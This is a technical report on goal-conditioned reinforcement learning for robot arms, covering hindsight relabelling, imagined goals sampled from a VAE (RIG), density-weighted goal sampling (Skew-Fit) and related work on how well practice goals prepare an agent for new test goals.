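# Imagined and self-proposed training goals, and how far they prepare an agent for new goals

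## How goal-conditioned agents are trained, and what counts as a new goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Ordinarily, the agent learns one task, defined by a fixed reward function. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent for many tasks by giving it a description of the desired outcome, called the goal, along with its view of the current situation. Researchers hope that a person can later request an outcome that never came up in training and the agent will achieve it. Whether that works depends partly on the practice goals, the goals the agent pursues during training. In one line of research, the agent chooses these goals itself.

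This report uses one example throughout. A person puts a small puck on a table in front of a robot arm, takes a photograph and moves the puck away. The arm must then push the puck back to where the photograph shows it, while a camera records the scene. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this task in simulation and on a real arm, with camera images as the only input.

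### Policies, rewards and values

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ takes the state $s$ (here, the camera view) and the goal $g$, and outputs an action $a$ (a small movement of the gripper) meant to achieve the goal. The reward also depends on the goal. A common choice is −1 at every step while the puck is further from its target than some tolerance, and 0 once it is close enough. Researchers call this reward sparse because an arm that misses by ten centimetres gets the same reward as one that never touches the puck.

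Most of these agents also learn a value function $Q(s,a,g)$, an estimate of the total future reward if the arm takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy towards $g$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the estimate towards a target built from the next state:

$$Q(s,a,g) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)$$

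The policy then favours actions with high $Q$. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that, for one natural choice of reward, $Q(s,a,g)$ equals the probability that the agent will be at $g$ at a randomly drawn future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be drawn.

"Reaching" a goal can mean different things. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents rewarded for every moment spent at the goal, for being there at one exact time, or for getting there at any point before a deadline. It proves that the best policies under these criteria can differ even in the same environment. If a puck slides over the target and off the other side before the deadline, the agent succeeds under the third criterion but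 earns little or nothing under the other two. Success rates from different papers therefore do not always measure the same thing.

### Goals as pictures

A photograph is an easy way to specify a goal, but it is hard to learn from because comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor measure of how far apart the two situations are. If the images show an arm and a puck, for example, the arm covers many pixels and the puck covers few, so an image with the arm in the right place and the puck in the wrong one can match the goal almost perfectly. The usual remedy is an encoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The space of those lists is called the latent space.

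A variational autoencoder (VAE) is one way to get such an encoder. It trains the encoder together with a decoder that must rebuild the image from the numbers, and a second term in the training loss pulls the encodings towards a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because of that second term, decoding a random point from the distribution usually gives a plausible image of the table with the puck in some position, possibly one it has never occupied. Distance in latent space can also serve as the reward, $r = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$, where $e$ is the encoder. A world model also estimates the encoding of the next view from the encoding of the present view and a push. By chaining such predictions, an agent can try out a series of pushes without moving the arm.

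The format of the goal limits what a person can ask for, as *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) points out. A photograph specifies everything in the frame, including the arm's posture, though the person probably cares only about the puck. Puck coordinates leave the arm free but can't specify anything else on the table. The format may also affect how well the agent handles unfamiliar goals. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) learned a representation from temporal distances, roughly the number of steps from one state to another. It outperformed earlier learned representations across 20 locomotion and manipulation tasks.

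### Learning from misses

The agent records its steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Each record holds the state, action, next state, goal and reward. When the reward is sparse, the early records are close to useless because the arm almost never puts the puck on target, so nearly every reward is −1.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from the failures. They give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored had the net been further to the right. In the table example, suppose the arm was aiming for the left corner and the puck stopped in the middle. The agent stores the episode as it happened, then changes the goal to the middle, recomputes the rewards, and stores the episode again as a success. This relabelling is valid because the goal affects which pushes the arm makes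 but not how the puck slides afterwards. It requires a reward that the agent can recompute for any goal and an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

In a toy problem where the agent must turn one string of $n$ bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, a standard deep Q-network solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The base algorithm solved none of three simulated arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), but it nearly mastered all three when relabelling was added. Substitute goals worked best when they were states the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight per recorded step. Performance fell with more than eight because too little of the buffer still had the original goals.

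Later methods draw goals from several sources. To train its value function, *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses the current state as the goal with probability 0.2, a later state with probability 0.5, and a state from anywhere in the dataset with probability 0.3. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) updates the agent on every goal after every step. Its benchmark, an adaptation of the survival game Craftax, has 512 goals, such as collecting wood or reaching a given dungeon level. Ordinary relabelling with all 512 goals ran 264 times slower than a network that outputs the values for every goal at once.

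Training can use a goal twice, first as a command that steers the arm while it gathers experience, and later as a label, which can only reuse pushes the arm has already made.

### Practice goals and test goals

Formally, training looks for the policy that maximises an average over practice goals:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_{\text{practice}}} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, g) \right] \right]$$

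The training objective is the average sum of discounted rewards the policy earns when it pursues goals drawn from the practice distribution $p_{\text{practice}}$. Test performance is the same average with goals drawn from $p_{\text{test}}$ instead. The learner usually does not know $p_{\text{test}}$, and Nair and colleagues give this as their reason for having the agent practise on goals of its own.

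A benchmark can hide the gap between practised and new goals by drawing training and test goals from the same distribution. The pushing task in the hindsight paper, for example, draws the box's starting position and its target uniformly from one 30-centimetre square in both training and testing. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) deliberately uses different distributions for training and testing. On an 8-by-8 grid, one training scheme picks each edge cell about three times as often as each interior cell, and the test covers every valid pair of start and goal.

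The choice of practice goals matters because real agents have limited experience and don't have a separate memory entry for every combination of state, action and goal. An agent without these limits could practise under any distribution that gives every goal some probability and end up equally good. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the value of a policy for a given goal does not depend on how often that goal is drawn, and that an optimal policy is optimal for each goal separately. For example, the best way to push the puck into the left corner is the same however often the arm practises the right corner.

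An agent has limited training experience, and bad goals use it up. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes uniform sampling as inefficient because many of the goals it picks are trivial, unreachable or redundant. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), which trains a language-model agent on goals written in words, 80% of the goals are impossible by design, and the agent has 500,000 episodes. If it sampled goals uniformly, it would use about 400,000 of those episodes on impossible goals.

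Practice goals also steer exploration. An arm that aims only for spots near the puck's starting place will record only short pushes, and relabelling cannot add longer ones. Ambitious goals help even when the agent fails to reach them. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) explains that a random goal often lies beyond everything the agent has achieved so far, so the agent tries variations on whatever came closest, and some of these land further out than before.

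The network uses one set of weights for all goals, so practice on one goal changes behaviour on the others. This can help: Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their agent learned faster with many training goals than with one, and they recommend practising many even if only one matters. It can also do harm, and the clearest evidence comes from Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They trained policies from recorded data, varying how far in the future the relabelled goals lay, and then tested every policy on the same tasks, with a perfect planner supplying nearby subgoals one at a time. Policies that learned by imitating the recorded actions got much worse as their training goals became more distant, even though they never had to pursue a distant goal during testing.

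Their explanation is that distant goals carry less information about the next action. A photograph of the table two steps from now helps identify which push to make now, but one from two hundred steps later helps little, because many different pushes could have led there. They write the information that the goal carries about the action, once the state is known, as $I(A;G \mid S)$, which can only stay the same or fall as the goal gets further away. A network trained mostly on uninformative goals learns to rely on the state and respond less to the goal, even when the goal is nearby.

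Performance fell much less for policies trained with reinforcement learning than for those trained by imitation, and a mixture that favoured near goals but still included distant ones could keep performance strong. However, goals picked at random from unrelated parts of the data hurt every algorithm tested. Training on a wider range of goals can therefore reduce performance, and the effect depends on the proportions of the mixture as well as its range.

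### Five kinds of test goal

A novel goal is one given at test time that the agent did not practise. Taken literally, this is a very weak condition, because positions on a table are continuous and almost every test photograph shows the puck in an exact position it has never occupied. The goal's relation to the practice goals is more important. Suppose, for example, that the table is a metre wide and that in practice the puck's starts and targets all lay within a 30-centimetre square at its centre.

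A goal *inside the covered range* is new but surrounded by goals the agent has practised. The agent only has to interpolate, so success is the least one should expect. Tests on new goals sampled from the practice distribution mostly measure this ability to interpolate.

*A new pairing of start and goal* combines a start and a goal that the agent has seen before, but not together. For example, the puck may have travelled from the left of the square to the middle in some episodes and from the middle to the right in others, but never from left to right. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes much of relabelling's success to the more diverse pairs it creates. But relabelling that takes its goals from later in the same episode cannot produce a left-to-right success from these recordings. That requires joining parts of separate trajectories,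 which researchers call stitching.

A goal can be *a new combination of familiar factors*. Suppose there is a second puck on the table, and during practice the agent has moved the red puck to the left side of the square and, at other times, the blue one, but never both at once. A goal photograph with both pucks on the left is new only in its combination. With a hundred distinguishable positions per puck, two pucks have about ten thousand arrangements and three have about a million, so an agent can cover every factor and still see only a small fraction of the combinations.

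A goal *outside the covered range* lies outside the support of the practice distribution, the set of goals that the distribution can produce, so the agent has to extrapolate. One example is a spot ten centimetres past the edge of the square, as long as the arm can get the puck there.

An *infeasible* goal is one that no sequence of actions can reach from the current state, such as a photograph of the puck hovering above the table when the arm can only push. Practice does not change whether a goal is feasible, and feasibility is easy to misjudge. In the sliding task of the hindsight paper, the target lies beyond the arm's reach, but the goal is feasible because the arm can strike the puck and let it glide. Feasibility also changes with the state. Once the puck has fallen to the floor, every photograph of it on the table is an infeasible goal for an arm that cannot reach down. Failure on an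 infeasible goal is not evidence of how well the agent generalises, so a test that includes such goals will understate its ability.

These kinds can overlap, and how a goal is classified depends on how it is described. For example, a goal photograph taken in evening light may show the puck well inside the square but look unlike any image in the training data. That goal is within the range covered in training if it is described by the puck's coordinates, but outside it if described by pixels.

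### Where self-set goals came from

The idea of learning many goals at once goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), whose DG-learning algorithm handled goals that change over time and transferred knowledge between them. The idea of having the agent choose its own goals developed largely in developmental robotics, which borrows from the way infants explore. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013), robots favoured the goals on which their competence was improving fastest. The robots were a many-jointed arm, a walking quadruped and an arm with a fishing rod. This method was more efficient than picking goals at random, and the robots also discovered which goals they could not learn to reach. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier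 and colleagues, 2017) set out the general scheme behind such systems.

In all of this work, an engineer still designed the space from which the robot drew its goals, such as the coordinates of a ball. Péré and colleagues removed that step by having a simulated learner watch an object move, compress the images into a latent space, and sample its goals there. When the learner used a VAE, its outcomes covered the range of physically possible ones as evenly as they did with the hand-designed space. The learned space was frozen once exploration began, so the learner could not revise it using what it found. RIG, a method Nair and colleagues introduced the same year, kept updating its latent space during practice.

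## Sampling practice goals from a learned latent space

Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG) samples its practice goals from the same VAE that compresses its camera images. Nair and colleagues did not give the agent puck coordinates, an external reward or a list of goals to practise.

### The training loop

1. The arm moves at random while the camera records. Nair and colleagues collected 100 images for a simple task in which the arm only has to move its own hand, and 10,000 for each of the others.
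2. A VAE trains on these images.
3. The agent encodes the images and fits a Gaussian to the encodings, with a separate mean and variance for each latent dimension. The encodings never match the VAE's standard bell curve exactly, so samples from the fitted curve look more like real encodings.
4. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a random point $z_g$ from this Gaussian. That point is the practice goal. The policy takes the encoded camera view $z$ and the goal $z_g$ and outputs a movement, to which the agent adds some noise for exploration.
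5. The steps go into the replay buffer. When the agent trains on them, it relabels about half with new goals drawn from the Gaussian and half with encodings of states that came later in the same episode.
6. For each relabelled step, the agent recomputes the reward, which is the negative latent distance between the view after the movement and the new goal, and updates the value function and the policy.
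7. Every few episodes, the VAE trains further on a mixture of old and new images. As the policy improves, the arm gets into situations that random movement never produced, and an encoder that had never seen them could give them arbitrary codes.

At test time, the agent encodes the person's photograph and passes the result to the policy in place of a sampled goal.

The policy, the value function and the reward all operate on latent vectors, so the agent doesn't need to generate an image of its goal, though researchers can decode $z_g$ to see what the arm is practising. One recorded push can serve as training data for any number of goals. This relabelling takes little computation because each goal requires only sampling a short vector and computing a distance.

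### One model with three jobs

The VAE encodes the policy's view of the table, measures how close the arm is to success and supplies the goals, so an error in it affects all three. The VAE may leave the puck out of its encodings, because omitting such a small object barely worsens the reconstructed image. If it does, the policy cannot tell where the puck is. The reward reaches its maximum once the arm is in the right posture, wherever the puck lies, and the sampled goals differ only in the arm's posture. The agent's own score would still look excellent, because it is computed from the same encodings.

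Only a measurement from outside the latent space would reveal this failure. Nair and colleagues used true positions to evaluate performance on the simulated tasks. On the real robot, they had no record of the puck's position during training, so their learning curve for pushing shows the latent reward, and they measured the final distances by hand.

A later system that took its reward from the latent space of a world model had a milder form of the problem. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) reports that a reward based on the angle between two latent vectors gave too much weight to the robot's own position, which is easy to match, and the resulting policies ignored the objects.

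Sharing one model also makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025) reran RIG on simulated reaching, pushing and pick-and-place, with final distances to the goal of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.13. They then built physical constraints into the VAE and filtered its samples for plausibility and reachability, which reduced the distances to about 0.10, 0.04 and 0.07. They attribute the improvement to more achievable goals, but their VAE also encodes the images differently, so some of it could come from a better representation of the table or a better reward.

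### Latent distance as a reward

Latent distance has a probabilistic reading. A VAE's encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud for each image, with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s)$, and RIG uses the mean as the encoding. The log-probability that the cloud for state $s$ gives to the goal $z_g$ is

$$\log q(z_g \mid s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_g - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma(s)^{-1} (z_g - \mu(s)) + \text{a normalising term}$$

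Bringing the encoding closer to the goal therefore makes the goal more probable given what the camera sees. The formula weights each latent dimension by the encoder's certainty about it. Nair and colleagues tried this weighting on the pushing task, but plain, unweighted distance did much better. They suspect that where the encoder is very certain, its tiny variances make the weighted rewards so large that learning is difficult. Plain latent distance also led to faster learning than comparing the images pixel by pixel.

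However, nothing in VAE training makes latent distance reflect the effort needed to get from one state to another, because neither term of the loss depends on how many pushes it takes to move the puck between two positions.

Latent distance and true distance can diverge badly, as Singh (2026) found with a different kind of encoder in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. The paper studied a world model of a simple two-room environment, in which a planner picks actions by minimising latent distance to the goal. For positions less than 20 units apart, latent distance rose with true distance (a correlation of 0.67). Beyond 40 units the correlation fell below 0.13, and past about 120 units latent distance shrank as true distance grew, so the planner could improve its score by moving away from the goal. The planner reached 13 of 50 goals set 100 steps away when it used latent distance, and 49 when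 Singh replaced that objective with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining and retrained nothing else.

Two of the four trained models Singh compared did not have this flaw. Their latent distances kept rising with true distance, and they reached 66% and 80% of the distant goals without any repair. Measurements also disagree about how the wall between the two rooms affects latent distance. Singh found latent distance to be 4% shorter between positions on opposite sides of the wall than between equally distant positions in one room. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of the same method in the same environment, found it 1.79 times longer, though for a single model trained before its pipeline was corrected. The geometry of the latent space seems to depend on details of the training run.

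RIG may be less exposed to this than Singh's planner, which looked only 25 steps ahead and so relied on the latent distance at that point even when the goal was 100 steps away. RIG's value function adds up future rewards, so RIG can in principle learn to accept a temporary increase in latent distance for a later decrease, provided the buffer contains examples of the decrease. A small open table is also an easy case because most goals are near and no walls block the way. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), by Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, tests RIG in mazes with a reward that only records whether the encoding is within a threshold of the goal. It warns that a reward based on the distance itself can mislead an agent.

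### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Nair and colleagues simulated a seven-jointed arm that had to move its hand to a position, push one puck, push two pucks, open a door, or pick up a small ball and place it. They compared RIG with an "oracle" that had the true positions for both observations and rewards, and with three adaptations of earlier methods. Two learned image encodings differently from RIG. The third applied hindsight experience replay directly to images, with pixel differences as its reward. The earlier methods had no procedure for choosing practice goals, so the researchers gave them real images from the test distribution. This gave them an advantage over RIG, which had to sample its own goals.

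RIG outperformed all three and came close to the oracle. On the hardest tasks, only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions. With two pucks, RIG beat the oracle. The researchers attribute this to local minima in the reward computed from true positions, where every small movement makes the reward worse although the pucks are still far from their targets.

The relabelling experiment is more informative about practice goals because it changes only one component. On the pushing task, relabelling with either later states from the same episode or VAE samples was much better than no relabelling. An even mixture of the two beat both by a large margin, and on the other simulated tasks it did at least as well as the alternatives. A plausible reason is that each makes up for a weakness of the other. Later states are goals the arm reached, so they supply examples of success, but they all lie along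 the path of one episode. VAE samples spread over everything the model has learned to represent, but most are far from what the arm was doing.

The mixture also works without a VAE. Nair and colleagues took three standard simulated robot tasks with known coordinates and drew half the substitute goals from later states and half uniformly from the goal space. With sparse rewards, the mixture did better on all three tasks than using later states alone. It also kept improving when the agent trained more on each batch of experience, whereas the original relabelling scheme did not. This is useful on a real robot, where extra computation is easier to get than extra movement.

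These results seem at odds with Zhou, Dong and Kao's finding that goals drawn from unrelated parts of the data hurt every algorithm they tested. It probably matters that Zhou and colleagues trained on fixed recordings, while a RIG agent goes on to pursue goals from the same Gaussian and can correct a wrong estimate by trying it out.

On the real arm, RIG learned to move the hand to a photographed position after 10,000 steps, about an hour of practice, and nearly matched an oracle with access to the true state. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 steps. Over 15 test attempts, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target (standard deviation 2.5). The baseline, hindsight experience replay on raw images, averaged 14.9 centimetres (standard deviation 5.4).

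A later description of the simulated task places the puck within a box of 30 by 20 centimetres, where two random points are about 13 centimetres apart on average. If the real table was similar, the baseline had learned almost nothing about pushing. RIG had clearly learned to push, though not precisely. The comparison cannot separate the effect of imagined goals from that of the encoder, because the baseline lacked both.

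### How new the test goals were

To make a test goal, the researchers put the simulated puck and arm in a sampled position and took a picture. They sampled positions from the same part of the table where the puck had been during practice, so the test goals lie within the range covered in practice.

In a further experiment, the agent trained with two pucks on the table in every episode and was then tested with zero, one or two, chosen at random in each episode. It performed no worse than in tests where both pucks were always present. The training images had always shown both pucks, so this is good evidence that the encoder copes with a missing object. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can handle new combinations, because the agent had already practised moving each puck, each puck and its target stayed in their own half of the workspace, and removing a puck leaves less to do. Training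 with one puck and testing with two would have been harder.

How well the practice goals covered the test goals depends on the images used to train the first VAE, and the published accounts of these images differ. Nair and colleagues write that a random policy collected them. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), the same six people, write in *Skew-Fit* that RIG's VAE was trained beforehand on images sampled uniformly from each environment's state space. An arm moving at random often misses the puck, so its images would mostly show the puck where it started. Uniform sampling, which is easy in a simulator, would show the puck everywhere. If the later account is right, the VAE in the simulated tasks was trained on images of the whole range of possible goals before the agent began to practise, so the experiments give little evidence about whether the agent could have discovered that range by itself.

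In one version, Nair and colleagues didn't train the VAE in advance. It learned only from what the agent saw and was updated every 3,000 steps. The policy was good, and far better than with an untrained VAE. But for pushing, they made the task easier by cutting the goal area to three quarters of its width.

### Why the sampler stays narrow

The VAE learns to reproduce its training images in roughly the proportions in which they occur. If the arm rarely moves the puck, few of those images show the puck moved, so few sampled goals require moving it.

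This narrowness reinforces itself. Let $p_t(s)$ be the distribution of states the agent visits in round $t$ of practice, and let $q_{t+1}(g)$ be the goal sampler fitted to them. Then

$$q_{t+1} \approx p_t, \qquad p_{t+1}(s) = \int p(s \mid g)\, q_{t+1}(g)\, dg$$

where $p(s \mid g)$ describes where the policy ends up when it aims for $g$. A perfect policy ends up exactly where it aims, so $p_{t+1} = q_{t+1} \approx p_t$, and the agent practises the same range of goals indefinitely. New states can enter only through accidents: noise in the arm's movements, or a sample that happens to fall slightly beyond the data.

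With an imperfect policy, the range of goals can shrink. Suppose the puck has moved in 5% of the images, so about 5% of the goals call for moving it. If the arm reaches half of those goals and otherwise leaves the puck alone, only about 2.5% of the new images will show a moved puck. Old images in the buffer slow the decline, but nothing in the method reverses it.

Pong and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulated building with four rooms. They replaced the learned policy with one that reached almost any goal it received, so that only the sampler could limit exploration. When they fitted the sampler to past states without adjustment, most goals stayed near the starting point. They then ran RIG on the robot tasks without pretraining the VAE, and decoded its goals. In the decoded goals, the door was always closed, the puck was usually at its starting position, and the object to be picked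 up was always in the same place. The policies learned to reach only states close to where they began. RIG started to open a real door after about five hours of practice, while a version that gave rare states more weight in training the VAE occasionally opened it after three.

Castanet and colleagues found a similar limit in four mazes and in a task where brick walls box in a robot arm. They spread the test goals evenly over each environment, so many lay far outside anything the agent had practised. They used true positions to measure the share of these goals that the policy reached. Over four million steps, RIG's share levelled off early in every environment. In one maze the agent got stuck at the first U-turn, and nearly all of its sampled goals lay in the part it already knew. The VAE was still training, but its encodings had almost stopped changing.

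Castanet and colleagues tested whether RIG would do better if it chose more carefully among its sampled goals. They drew 100 candidates at a time and tried four published selection rules, two that favour unfamiliar goals and two that favour goals of intermediate difficulty. With the best rule, which favoured unfamiliar goals, RIG still reached fewer than 60% of the test goals on average. Changing the VAE's training data to emphasise poorly represented images, with no selection rule, brought the figure to 80%. Selection can only pick from what the VAE generates, and when the training data contains very few images of the far side of the maze, no point in the latent space decodes to a picture of it. The rules based on difficulty also discard goals in poorly explored places as too hard, because the codes for those places tend to be vague, which lowers the agent's estimate of its chances of reaching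 them.

A wider range of images creates a different problem, because RIG treats everything in its data as reachable at any time. In *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) call this assumption a key limitation of RIG.

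## Weighting practice goals towards rarely visited states

RIG samples goals from a VAE trained on images of states the agent has visited, so it seldom picks states the agent has rarely reached. Skew-Fit, introduced by Pong and colleagues, keeps most of RIG but gives images of rarely visited states more weight when training the VAE. If the puck has been in the far corner only a few times, those few images get more weight, so the VAE generates the far corner as a goal more often and the arm practises pushing the puck there.

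### Diverse goals and reachable goals

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For regions with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. It is zero when one region has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ regions are equally likely. The entropy of the practice goals is therefore a measure of goal coverage, and $e^H$ gives an effective number of regions. It is a coarse measure. An agent that spreads its goals evenly over 90 of 100 regions and never practises the other ten has 98% of the maximum entropy.

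Pong and colleagues want an agent that can get to many states and that also goes to the one a person asks for. They express both wishes as the mutual information between the state $S$ that the agent reaches and its goal $G$:

$$I(S;G) = H(S) - H(S \mid G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

In the first form, the states should vary overall (high $H(S)$) but be predictable once the goal is known. This is hard to optimise directly because $H(S)$ depends on everything the policy does. The second form has the same value but divides the objective more conveniently. The agent should set itself diverse goals (high $H(G)$), and an observer who sees only the final state should be able to tell what the goal was (low $H(G \mid S)$). An arm scores zero if it ignores its goals, however diverse they are, or if it always succeeds but only ever has one goal.

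Taken literally, the formula gives the highest score to an arm that always pushes the puck to the side opposite the goal, since the observer could still work out the goal. The choice of reward, $\log q(G \mid S)$, prevents this. It is the log-probability that a chosen model assigns to the goal given the state, and its average is a lower bound on $-H(G \mid S)$. RIG's latent-distance reward is an approximation of the same kind, so RIG already targets the second term, and Skew-Fit adds the first.

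Many other exploration methods give the agent a bonus for entering unfamiliar states. Pong and colleagues object that such an agent forgets each state as soon as others become more novel, and that nobody can tell it to go back. When they added this kind of bonus to the reward on a simulated door-opening task, the agent performed poorly at all six bonus strengths they tried.

### The weighting rule

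As before, let $p_t(s)$ be the distribution of states visited in round $t$ and $q_t$ the goal sampler. Ideally, the next sampler would learn from states spread evenly over everything reachable. The agent cannot draw such states, because it does not know what is reachable, but it can correct the states it has by weighting each one by $1/p_t(s)$. It doesn't know $p_t$ either, so Skew-Fit substitutes the density that the current VAE assigns to the state, and softens the correction with an exponent $\alpha$:

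$$\tilde p_t(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_t(s)\, q_t(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0, \qquad q_{t+1} \approx \tilde p_t$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that three regions of the table, equal in size, receive 90%, 9% and 1% of the visits, and that the VAE has these proportions right. The next round's goals are then divided as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Near | Middle | Far | Entropy (nats) | Effective regions |
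|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| −1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 3.0 |

With $\alpha = -1$, the goals are spread evenly after one round, but this relies heavily on density estimates for the rarest states, where the VAE has the least data. An exponent of −0.5 evens out the goals more slowly but is less sensitive to errors in those estimates. If the arm always succeeds, the goals are split about 53%, 30% and 17% in the second round, and 43%, 32% and 25% in the third.

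In each loop, the agent pursues goals and stores the states it sees. It then estimates the density of the stored states and computes their weights. Next, it draws a new training set from the buffer, with replacement, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight. Finally, it trains the VAE on that set.

Resampling images by weight gives steadier updates than keeping the original training set and multiplying each image's loss by its weight, because multiplying lets an occasional enormous weight dominate an update. On images of the simulated door, Pong and colleagues found that when the weighting was strong, multiplying the loss made the variance of the updates extremely large, while resampling kept it close to that of ordinary training.

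They also checked whether the weighting corrects a lopsided dataset. An arm moving at random had produced images in which the door was nearly always closed. They measured each VAE's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on a test set that represented the door positions evenly. A VAE trained on even data scored 20,175.4, compared with 20,178.0 for one trained on the lopsided data and 20,175.9 for one trained on the lopsided data with weighting. The weighting removed about four fifths of the gap between the first two scores.

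Skew-Fit doesn't always use imagined goals. On the simulated puck task, the agent sampled goals from the VAE, as RIG does. On the other three image-based tasks, it drew real states from the weighted buffer and encoded them. Pong and colleagues found that both methods work well, so the benefit seems to come more from the weighting than from the VAE's ability to generate scenes that never occurred.

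### What the convergence proof assumes

Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution of goals converges to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even though the agent starts without knowing which states are valid. They show that each round raises the distribution's entropy unless it is already uniform, so the process can settle only at the uniform distribution. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round and three further conditions that a real robot may not meet.

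Weighting works only if every state already has some chance of occurring, because a weight can multiply a small number of visits but has no effect on a state with none. The argument that this condition holds is that a policy with some random actions will eventually visit every state, provided each one can be reached from every other state. This fails if, for example, a puck falls off the table and the agent can't put it back. Even when every state is reachable, visiting them all can take a long time. The image-based agents kept 100,000 steps in the buffer, so a state that occurs once in a million steps will usually be missing from it.

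The states reached must also be at least as diverse as the goals. Suppose the goals are split evenly among the three regions, but the arm achieves only half of those in the middle region and a tenth of those in the far region, and otherwise leaves the puck in the near region. Its visits then divide 80%, 17% and 3%, with an entropy of 0.59, compared with 1.10 for the goals. The weights come from $q_t$, which here is the distribution of goals rather than visits. Since $q_t$ is flat, every state gets the same weight, and the next round of goals has the same uneven split as the visits.

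If the arm never improves and the agent learns only from each round's new data, repeating the calculation with $\alpha = -1$ leads to about 68% of goals in the near region, 27% in the middle region and 5% in the far region. This is far from uniform, but without weighting, the middle region's share would halve every round and the far region's would fall tenfold. Weighting therefore helps even when the guarantee fails, and the goals become more evenly spread as the arm improves.

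The third condition is that the estimated and true log-densities are positively correlated over the visited states. Some negative $\alpha$ close enough to 0 will then raise the entropy, but the theorem doesn't specify how close. If the density estimates are exact, any $\alpha$ from −1 up to 0 raises it. Pong and colleagues expect the correlation to hold when the policy is accurate, because the states it visits are then the goals it was given. They left the data unweighted for the first 5,000 steps because neither the policy nor the VAE is accurate early in training.

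### From corridors to a real door

In a square corridor with sides two units long, Pong and colleagues ran a test like the one in the four-room building. The agent reached whatever goal it chose, give or take a small random error (standard deviation 0.05 units). Its visits soon became nearly uniform around the corridor with weighting, but it stayed in its starting corner without it. When the agent also had to learn the policy, the weighted version learned the task consistently, while the unweighted one often failed and did badly on goals far from the start.

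For a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to given positions, they set $\alpha$ to −2.5, outside the range that the proof covers. With that exponent, the rule goes past a uniform distribution and chooses the rarest states most often. In the table example, it would send 96% of the goals to the far region.

The image-based tasks were pushing a puck, opening a door and picking up an object in simulation, and opening a door with a real robot arm. In simulation, Skew-Fit learned faster than earlier methods and performed substantially better by the end. In the examples of states reached, Skew-Fit got to the harder goals and RIG did not. When Pong and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from −1 to 0, the best value depended on the task, but −1 always beat no weighting.

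RIG had no pretrained VAE in this comparison. Leaving out pretraining is the right way to test whether an agent can discover its own range of goals, but the margin over RIG might be smaller if a simulator could supply evenly distributed images for pretraining.

On the real door, where nobody reset the arm or the door between episodes, Skew-Fit reached a success rate of about 95% after roughly five and a half hours. All of these test goals were positions the robot could physically produce. Many were outside the range covered at the start of training, but weighting had expanded that range to include them by the end. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can widen its own practice, but they don't show how well it would do on goals beyond that wider range.

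### Aiming at the frontier

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* that uniform goals may be a good target for what an agent should master but a slow way to explore. Since relabelling lets an agent train on any goals, they argue that it should pursue the ones that bring the most useful states into its buffer. Their method, MEGA, is designed to raise the entropy of everything the agent has achieved so far.

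A few extra visits to a region raise that entropy by an amount that grows with $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the region's current share. For the near, middle and far regions of the table, $-\ln p$ is 0.1, 2.4 and 4.6. Since the arm may end up somewhere other than its goal $\hat g$, the value of pursuing $\hat g$ is an average over the outcomes $g'$:

$$\text{value}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}_{g' \sim p(g' \mid \hat g)}\left[-\ln p(g')\right]$$

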